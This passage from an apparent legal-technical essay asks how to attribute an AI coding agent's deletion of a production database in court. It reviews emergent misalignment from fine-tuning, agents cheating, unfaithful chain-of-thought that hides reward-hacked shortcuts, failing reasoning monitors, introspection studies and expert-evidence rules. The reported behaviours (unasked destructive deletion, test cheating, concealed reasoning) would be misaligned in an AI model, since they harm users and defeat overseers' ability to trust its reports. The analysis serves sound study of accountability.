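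### When someone else fine-tuned the model

Even if a tendency came from training, the developer may not have caused it, because fine-tuning by another company can change a model far more than that company intended.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model praised the enslavement of humans by AI and gave dangerous advice when asked about subjects unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

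In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them, so the feature helped cause the behaviour.

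In court, though, both companies could use this finding. The developer can show that its release almost never behaved this way. The company that did the fine-tuning can answer that it supplied only bad code, and that the villainous persona was already in the weights. Both are right, because the behaviour required both the persona and the fine-tuning. Any percentage split between them would be a convention, as with the careless instruction and model Y. Foreseeability may matter more. After 2025, neither a developer that sells fine-tuning nor a business customer that reads the research can plausibly say that nobody knew narrow training might have broad effects.

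If the developer's release is still available, an investigator can give it and the fine-tuned version the same instruction and count how often each takes the disputed action. Fine-tuning also leaves traces inside a model. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and it inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method could help a user who doesn't know what the deployer did to the model. Nobody has reported that Cursor fine-tuned the model in the PocketOS case.

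### From a tendency to a single act

Suppose PocketOS proves that Opus 4.6 tends to misuse keys and that Anthropic's training produced the tendency. It still has to show that the tendency caused this deletion. Courts know the problem from cases about toxic chemicals, where a claimant must prove both that a substance can cause a disease and that it caused the claimant's own. As with an edited instruction, comparing two rates gives a minimum. If the disputed model takes an action at rate p₁ and a comparison model does so at rate p₀ in the same circumstances, the share of the first model's actions that wouldn't have happened with the second is at least

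(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

At least 99% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating in Gray Swan's runs depended on the choice of model if the comparison is GPT-6.2 Astra, but that minimum falls to 19% if the comparison is Grok 4.7. The claimant would therefore choose Astra as the comparison, and the developer would choose Grok.

An average can also be a poor guide to a single incident. A model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 has an average of 4%, which is far too low for an incident resembling that one scenario and too high for an incident resembling any of the others. The choice of tendency matters just as much. Anthropic's earlier report of a borrowed token helps PocketOS explain the use of the key, but Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 was relatively careful about destructive steps, which makes it harder to attribute the deletion to a general habit.

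Sometimes a model has the tendency, but something else caused the act. A model that occasionally deletes volumes unasked might have deleted a particular one because it read instructions to do so on a web page. Agents can also pick up habits after training. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty shared file. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier file had been empty. Someone who examined only the second problem could easily have mistaken the 70% rate for a product of training.

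American courts generally don't allow evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. An investigator has less need to argue from a model's character, because they can put the model back into the same situation. They could give several models the PocketOS record up to the credential error and let each continue 100 times. If Opus 4.6 deleted the volume in 90 continuations and comparable models each did so in 2, at least 98% of Opus 4.6's deletions from that point would have depended on the model.

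## Whether the agent's stated reasoning can be believed

Coding agents usually write out their reasoning as they work, and a judge can read it without an expert's help. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would quote a line like "the user wants this volume cleared" if the agent wrote it just before the deletion, and PocketOS would quote one like "nobody asked for this, but it will fix the error". Nobody has published that text. Even with the full text, whichever side quoted it would have to show that the stated reason produced the command, because models often write convincing reasons for outputs that had other causes.

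### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four requirements for a chain of thought:

- Each step has to matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
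- The conclusion has to depend on the stated steps, and not on some other factor that the steps merely justify.
- The text has to include every important cause, though not every computation.
- The reasoning has to meet the normal standards for its subject, such as logic or law.

The last requirement matters least in a dispute, because an investigator wants an accurate account of the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is bad. Barez and colleagues also say this requirement isn't strict.

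A model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its attribution graph showed ordinary addition alongside something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, the model said it had added the digits and carried the one. A reader would have had no reason to doubt this, because people learn to add that way at school.

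An agent's explanation can also help predict an action without identifying its cause. Suppose an agent nearly always writes "I'll tidy up first" before deleting files. A monitor could use the phrase as a warning, even if the agent would have deleted them without writing it. This is enough for a company that wants to stop bad actions in time, but not for a court that wants to know where an action came from.

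### The hint experiment

Researchers can't compare a model's text with everything it computed. Instead, they add a cause of their own and check whether the text mentions it:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
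4. They count how many of these cases contain reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The share from the last step is the "faithfulness rate", although it measures only one part of faithfulness.

In early tests, models' explanations often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always came in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, that their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested models trained to reason at length by putting hints in their prompts. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

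Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
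|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' reasoning acknowledged information that looked like cheating most often and social pressure least often. The professor's opinion is probably the closest of these to a user's suggestion, and the reasoning did not acknowledge it in almost half the cases. If agents behave similarly, a user's suggestion could change what an agent does without appearing in its reasoning, which would make the action look more like the agent's own idea than it was.

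Some of these cases may be false alarms. Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so a model may have changed its answer by chance, leaving no influence for its reasoning to report. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to first place, gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs, so chance can't explain most of the table. But if 186 of the 650 cases in its first row were also chance changes, and the reasoning reported no influence in any of them, the reporting rate for the remaining cases would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

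Two earlier results that Young cites are more worrying for attribution. In one, Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. A model's reasoning may therefore discuss an odd instruction at length but omit a shortcut that training rewarded.

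The test also works only on models that follow the hints. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used them much less than earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings, which left few cases to count.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed in the meantime, but part of the gap may come from how each study decided what to count. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases:

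| Classifier | All cases | Professor hint | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| The same search, then a vote of three AI judges on the rest | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

On the professor hint, the last two classifiers agreed in 56.5% of cases. That sounds better than it is, because two classifiers that say "yes" this often would agree in 53.7% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

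κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 883 cases the search and the panel accepted reasoning that Sonnet rejected, and the reverse happened in only two. Matching set phrases shows whether the reasoning mentions the professor, while Sonnet looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor. A model might write "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then produce a derivation of B that it would never have produced otherwise. Its reasoning would mention the professor but give the wrong impression of how it reached B.

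The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Opposing expert witnesses could truthfully give a court different figures, 97% and 54%, for how often models acknowledged a professor's influence. Young did not check the classifiers against answers labelled by people, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. On this evidence, the hint test lacks both the known error rate and the agreement among analysts that Premise 3 requires.

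### Whether silence makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that when a model's stated reasoning leaves out a hint, this often shows only that the reasoning is incomplete. A model's computation is spread over many components, and any short text about it has to leave things out. They reproduced the poor results, with at least 80% of cases failing the hint test in their smaller models. They then examined the failures in other ways.

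One check replaced the whole chain of thought with "..." to see whether the answer changed. In many settings, it changed in more than 20% of the failed cases, and in one setting the figure was 72%. When the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

Another check separated the hint's influence into two routes. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint and c_h the reasoning it wrote with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

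direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the prompt has no hint and the model uses reasoning it wrote without one. If adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 40%, the direct effect is 30 points. If leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all of their smaller models and on every set of questions. The hint had changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer, even though none of the reasoning mentioned the hint.

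This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning is only decoration. It helps less with attribution, because a text can describe the later steps of a process accurately without mentioning how the process began, which is what matters in a dispute between a user and a developer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 samples, this chance reached almost 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For the less obvious hints, it hardly rose as k increased. If every sample had the same chance of mentioning the hint, 13% per sample would be enough to reach almost 90% in 16 tries. A dispute usually concerns a single run with a single chain of thought, so this result is better evidence that the model can mention a hint than that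 the recorded reasoning is complete. An investigator could still use the method to find possible causes, by resampling the reasoning at the disputed step and reading what the other versions mention.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, says the newer data support this. Some of the evidence comes from coding, where monitors that read the chain of thought have been highly reliable at catching frontier models cheating. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which monitoring failed even though the model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer. These cases count against a common argument for trusting such monitors, which is that a hard task forces the model to write down its intermediate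 steps, so the text has to contain the real work. If that argument is right, the text is more credible about a plan spread over several files than about a single command, which a model can write without any preparation.

One test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful also cannot stand in for another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one test at a time. One such test checks whether a model changes its answer after someone inserts a mistake into its reasoning. Among the tests that alter the reasoning text, success on one improved the result on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second. So if a developer reports that its model's reasoning is "faithful", a court should ask which test the model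 passed.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Average rates don't show whether a particular chain of thought is faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to judge individual cases from the model's activations. Their method, VERITAS, translates the activations at each stage of the reasoning into the words they make the model more likely to write. A simple classifier then compares the changes in these words across stages with patterns from reasoning already labelled faithful or unfaithful.

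The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful cases and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five sets of questions, VERITAS averaged 0.749 on a Qwen model and 0.737 on a Llama model, while the best alternatives scored 0.655 and 0.644 respectively. An AI judge that read only the text averaged about 0.575 on the Qwen model and did worse than guessing on one set of biology questions. Jurors would also have only the text, though the study didn't test people.

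An accuracy of 0.74 is still low for a court. Suppose that 30 of 100 chains of thought are unfaithful and the detector classifies 74% of each kind correctly. It would flag about 22 unfaithful ones and 18 faithful ones, so about 18 of its 40 flags would be wrong. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, and Wang and colleagues tested it on questions with short answers, which are much simpler than an agent's run.

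Good results don't show that an agent's stated reasoning is accurate either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much each step of a chain of thought depended on earlier text that didn't logically support it. This dependence was greater when models were uncertain of the answer, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. An agent may therefore misstate why it took one step even if it did the rest of the task properly.

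### When the reasoning cites the user

The hint experiments measure how often a model's stated reasoning omits a real cause. A developer who quotes "the user asked for this" from an agent's reasoning needs to know how often the causes it cites are real. None of these studies measured that. Researchers would have to collect runs in which the agent cited its instruction, rerun them without the relevant words, and count how often the agent no longer took the action.

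An agent's statement that "the user asked for this" could be wrong in several ways. A model may be mistaken about who wrote a text, since models identify sources partly by style. It could therefore attribute an injected web page to the user if the page is written like a user's message. In OpenClaw, the main agent writes a subagent's instructions, but they carry the label "user", so the subagent could write "the user asked for this" about a request that came from the main agent.

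A habit from training is even easier to miss. The model can quote an instruction from its input, but a tendency to use any key it finds isn't written there. If that tendency causes the action, the model may still explain it by citing whichever part of the instruction fits best. Methods that rank the earlier text in a run have the same bias, so their agreement with the stated reasoning shouldn't count as independent support.

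Even when an agent's stated reasoning is faithful, it has the same limit as a reading of the activations. An agent that writes "the user wants this volume cleared" could be accurately reporting what it believes but have misunderstood the user.

The text in evidence may also be only a summary. Some providers don't release a model's full reasoning, and OpenClaw's transcripts contain only what the provider returned. Young measured something similar in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* by comparing the models' reasoning with the answers they gave to users. Of 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer:

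| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In 93% of cases, the reasoning of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B contained words that could refer to the hint, but none of its 819 answers did. The model may not have been hiding anything, since the prompt asked it to choose one option and so gave it little reason to discuss the hint again. Young also searched for ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons. Still, the comparison shows that the answer a user sees can leave out much of what was in the model's reasoning.

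A provider's summary can drop a cause that the full reasoning mentions, because a summary has to leave things out. The summary "the agent resolved a credential problem" may be accurate and still omit the sentence that the dispute depends on. A summary should therefore count as weaker evidence than the full text, especially when it doesn't mention a possible cause. Training can also make the full reasoning look better than the process behind it.

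### Explanations after the event

The PocketOS agent's "confession" came too late to have affected the deletion, but it could still be evidence of what influenced the deletion, just as a witness's memory can be evidence of a past event.

Šekrst takes two conditions for such evidence from the philosophy of testimony. The reference condition requires a report to be about the system that makes it, and the causation condition requires the report to depend on the state it describes. People normally meet both. Someone who says it is raining gives evidence about the weather because the rain is part of why they say it. If they would have said it in any weather, their statement would not be evidence of rain.

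The models that Šekrst studied did not meet both conditions. One of them, asked to write its own diary, described a typical human day. She also traced their denials of consciousness to their training, and she argues that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Likewise, if post-training rewards a model for accepting blame when a user is angry, the model may confess whether or not the confession is accurate. Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom invent things that harm them. A model has no comparable reason to avoid blame, so its confession doesn't deserve that extra weight.

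The reference condition is the easier one to check for the PocketOS reply. If Crane asked in the same session, "I" plausibly meant the agent that had just acted. If someone pasted the log into a new session with a different model, the reply would be that model's interpretation of the log, written in the first person.

The best evidence on the causation condition comes from Lindsey (2026). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether Anthropic's models can report on their own earlier activations. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through a process inside the model, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify. That requirement is useful in a dispute because an explanation drawn from the log adds nothing an investigator couldn't find there.

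In one experiment, Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before the models could answer, the software filled in their replies with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether they had meant to say that or it was an accident, the models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could get this right by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. To tell these apart, Lindsey repeated the test after adding a pattern of activations for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence. The visible text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

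Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. A pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did the "bread" pattern when Lindsey added it after the reply rather than before. The model could still copy the original sentence correctly, so the added pattern hadn't replaced what it was reading. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it depended on adding the pattern at the right layer.

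So a model's statement about what it intended can depend on its earlier internal state, as the causation condition requires. But in the same experiment, the model also claimed an intention that a researcher had planted, and invented a reason for it. A model's statement that it meant to do something may therefore contain some information about its earlier state, even if the explanation that follows contains none.

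The ability is also unreliable. In a separate test, Lindsey told the models that someone might insert a "thought" into their activations. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted thought only about 20% of the time, though they almost never reported one that wasn't there. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. A model might similarly detect that an action was out of character and then give a familiar but false reason for it.

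How someone asks also seems to matter. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining that someone might insert a thought, just 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the inserted concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that the ability to notice inserted concepts was strongest when a model was writing as the assistant its post-training had produced, so the ability seems to come largely from post-training. Crane's question was pointed and came from an angry customer, and a neutral question might have produced a different account.

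The reply could draw on the model's earlier state only if the earlier text was still in its input. A language model's activations at each point depend on the text up to that point, so processing the same text again recreates them almost exactly. If Cursor had dropped the agent's reasoning or replaced it with a summary by the time Crane asked, the activations from that reasoning were gone too.

An investigator could test the confession by inserting a deletion that the model didn't choose into a copy of the record and asking Crane's question again. If Opus 4.6 gave the same explanation, with the same guess about staging, then the explanation didn't depend on whether the model had chosen the deletion. The investigator could also show the original record to a different model and ask what the agent was thinking. If that model's account closely matched the confession, the confession would probably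 contain nothing beyond what the record showed.

### Testing a stated reason

An agent's stated reason, if untested, is best treated as a lead. It deserves more attention if the model wrote it before the action, if the full text survives, and if it is specific enough to check, like "this token should have access to the volume" rather than "I need to fix this error", which fits almost any next step. Even then, it isn't enough to establish where an action came from, because models often leave out influences that changed their answers.

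A counterfactual test can raise or lower its value. Suppose the reasoning before a deletion either cites a phrase in the instruction, such as "clean up staging", or doesn't, and an investigator reruns the agent many times without that phrase:

| | Deletions become rare | Deletions continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning cites the phrase | The phrase mattered, and the reasoning may show how | The phrase did nothing, or another cause was enough without it |
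| Reasoning doesn't cite it | The phrase mattered, and the reasoning left it out | There is no sign that the phrase mattered |

In the left-hand column, the test alone shows that the phrase made a difference. A matching reason offers an explanation of how, which the investigator can test by restoring the phrase, removing the sentence of reasoning that cites it, and letting the agent continue from there. If deletions became rare again, the phrase probably worked through that sentence. If they didn't, the sentence probably had no effect, or the model reached the same idea without it. Models can sometimes detect words they didn't write, so any edit might change what the agent does. The investigator should therefore also remove an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison.

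If the agent's stated reason conflicts with the test result, investigators should usually trust the test on whether the phrase had an influence, as long as they ran enough trials and kept the rest of the run the same. The stated reason may still point to a second cause that a single edit couldn't reveal.

The PocketOS confession gives one reason that an investigator could test this way, which is the agent's guess that the deletion would affect only staging. The investigator could restart the run just before the deletion command and add a line to the record stating that the volume held the live database. If Opus 4.6 then almost always stopped, a mistaken belief about the volume would credibly explain the loss, as the confession claimed. If it still deleted the volume just as often, the guess can't have been what led to the deletion.

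## Reliability standards for expert evidence

If PocketOS sued and its expert had rerun the agent a thousand times, a judge would first decide whether the jury could hear about the reruns, because courts exclude expert evidence they find too unreliable. The rules for doing this apply to expert testimony about language models, although they weren't written with them in mind.

### What the judge has to find

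Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury to decide a disputed fact
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

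The rule has included the words "more likely than not" only since 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh instead of enforcing them.

To decide whether a method is reliable, judges usually turn to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. It listed five factors to consider: whether the method can be tested and has been, its error rate, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools could fail this test without thorough independent validation,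 partly because vendors keep their algorithms secret. Courts in some states, including New York and California, still focus on general acceptance when a scientific technique is new.

Canadian courts use a somewhat different test. Under *R v Mohan* (1994), expert evidence must be relevant and necessary, the expert must be properly qualified, and no other rule may exclude the evidence. The judge then weighs its benefits against its drawbacks, and the Supreme Court of Canada has approved the *Daubert* factors as a guide to novel science. To be necessary, the evidence must go beyond what jurors could work out for themselves. They can read "fix the staging environment" without help, but they may need an engineer to explain what competent engineers take it to require. Since 2015 an expert must also be able and willing to be impartial. Working for one side doesn't automatically disqualify an expert,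 which matters here because the people who know a closed model's weights best work for its developer. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a committee in Ontario has drafted rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026.

### Proposed Rule 707

Interpretability experts often use AI systems in their own work. In the CHIVE experiments, for example, one Claude model designed the prompt edits and a judge model scored the explanations. The Advisory Committee believes Rule 702 already covers AI output when a testifying expert relies on it. The rule doesn't clearly cover output that a party presents without an expert, or through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output.

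Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 isn't close to becoming law. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, and the public could comment on it until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to advance it, and it still hadn't decided whether the courts needed a rule. It wanted to hear from technology experts first, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date more than three years away.

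The committee's draft note is still a useful guide to what a judge might want to know. It recommends considering whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances like those of the case, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find the result unreliable, but the party offering it can overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate. Under that approach, an expert wouldn't have to understand Opus 4.6's internals to testify about how it behaves, as long as the expert's test had a good record on known cases.

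Neither rule fits the PocketOS agent's "confession" well. It resembles a participant's account more than an expert's analysis, so Rule 707 might not cover it. The committee also thinks the rule against hearsay probably doesn't apply to AI output, because that rule exists to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A judge could still exclude the confession if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

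### Valid in general and valid in the case

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that match a sample to a source, such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison. It distinguished two kinds of validity, which correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured rates that are good enough for its intended use. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner was able to use it reliably and did so in the case at hand.

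For methods that depend on an examiner's judgment, PCAST wanted studies in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. It didn't accept long experience or professional confidence as a substitute. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, although its false match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 cases based on one of the two best studies and 1 in 18 based on the other. Bite mark comparison didn't meet the standard. Courts don't have to follow PCAST's report, and the US Justice Department has disputed parts of it.

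A test that reruns an agent could lack foundational validity or be applied invalidly. It would have foundational validity if studies showed that it usually distinguishes entailed actions from introduced choices. To apply it validly to the PocketOS deletion, the expert would have to recreate the original conditions closely. Even if the test were well validated, Anthropic could defeat the evidence by showing that the expert had run a newer model. Careful application also wouldn't help if the method lacked foundational validity. For example, an expert might follow every step for finding and labelling a feature and still have no evidence that such labels identify the causes of actions.

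### The *Daubert* factors

Every attribution method can produce a claim that someone could refute, provided the expert states it precisely enough. The methods differ more in what researchers have measured about their errors:

| Method | A result that would count against the claim | Evidence about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning with an edited instruction | The action is just as common without the words that supposedly caused it | Sampling error, which anyone can calculate |
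| Restarting a recorded run | Redrawing the supposedly decisive step doesn't change the outcome | Sampling error, and tests on small artificial cases |
| Ranking the earlier text | Removing the top-ranked text changes nothing | The best system named the wrong source in over a third of cases |
| Reading activations | The reading leads to wrong predictions about new inputs | Didn't improve predictions of what a prompt edit would do |
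| Changing activations | Suppressing the component leaves the action unchanged | No general error rate for agents |
| Tracing training data | Retraining without the examples leaves the habit in place | Accurate predictions, but only on small training runs |
| Reading the stated reasoning | Removing the stated reason changes nothing | The best detector was about 74% accurate on short questions |

Labels for activations are the hardest claims to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el doctor" could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training data could not show which. If it represents "doctor", the model treats doctors as men by default, whereas if it represents "male", the model is only expressing a gender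 that the text supplied. A feature that was active just before the PocketOS deletion might likewise represent "unauthorised access" or "error recovery", if the two usually occurred together in the texts used to label it. To find out which, the expert would need to test the feature on inputs that contain one without the other.

An expert can also protect a claim from refutation by adjusting it. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi require any mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable. They also prefer explanations that are "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would improve the score. Suppose an expert says that one feature caused the deletion, but the agent still deletes the volume when the expert suppresses that feature.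 The expert then says that a backup feature took over. Models do contain backups, so this may be true, but it makes the explanation more complicated. The added complexity would be justified if it led to a successful new prediction, such as that suppressing both features stops the deletion.

According to Šekrst, before a model's statements about itself could count as evidence, researchers would have to identify the internal state meant to explain those statements without relying on the statements themselves, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed. Lindsey's "bread" experiment comes close to this design. Nobody has run a similar experiment on an agent's account of why it deleted something.

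The second factor is the error rate, which is easy to confuse with sampling error. An expert who reruns an agent can calculate the sampling error in a measured frequency, but that doesn't measure how often experts are wrong when they conclude that a phrase required the deletion. None of the methods in the table has a measured error rate for that conclusion.

Interpretability evidence also lacks professional standards. DNA laboratories follow written procedures with required controls, but no professional body has specified how many times to rerun an agent, which edits to try, or when two slightly different actions count as the same one. An expert can announce these choices in advance, which helps somewhat, but the opposing expert may announce different ones.

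Peer review is a weaker check on reliability than a judge might expect. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a neural network performed the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because of how their experiments were run. A judge who had seen only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open with the same example.

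Scientists may accept a method for one use but not another. Researchers widely accept activation patching for finding which parts of a model affect an output, but that doesn't mean they accept it for deciding whether a user or a developer was the source of an action. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that a full mechanistic understanding of long agent runs is far beyond current capabilities. It predicts that companies will meet legal duties to explain an agent's actions mainly by reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes, which is close to the digital forensics that courts already know.

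Evidence from rerunning the agent probably has the best chance of satisfying Rule 702, if the expert testifies only about whether changing the wording changed what the agent did. A court could much more easily exclude an expert who read the agent's activations or quoted its reasoning without any intervention.

### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

Mechanistic evidence has particular trouble meeting PCAST's requirement of reproducibility. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured what happens when competent analysts study the same model with the same tool but different reasonable settings.

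Mahale tested the tool on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, using a behaviour that interpretability researchers have studied for years. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The tool looks for a circuit, a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that accounts for the behaviour. An analyst using it must choose, among other things, how to disable a connection, what altered text to compare with, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale identified seven such choices and took every option from published code. Before the main run, Mahale registered the analysis plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible result.

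This gave 15,840 combinations of settings, after Mahale excluded one search objective because the tool's code for it crashed. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the cut-off. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gave the layers most involved (early, middle or late) and how widely the behaviour was spread across the model.

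Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the chance that two combinations of settings lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of combinations that led to a given statement, the sum runs over all the statements, and N is the total number of combinations. If six analysts say "early" and four say "late", they form 45 pairs, of which 24 disagree, so F is 53%. In Mahale's study F was 73.2%, and the highest possible value with nine different statements is about 89%. The most common statement, which 41.1% of combinations led to, attributed the behaviour to the early layers and described it as widely distributed. The second most common, at 28.5%, contradicted the first by attributing the behaviour to a few components in the late layers.

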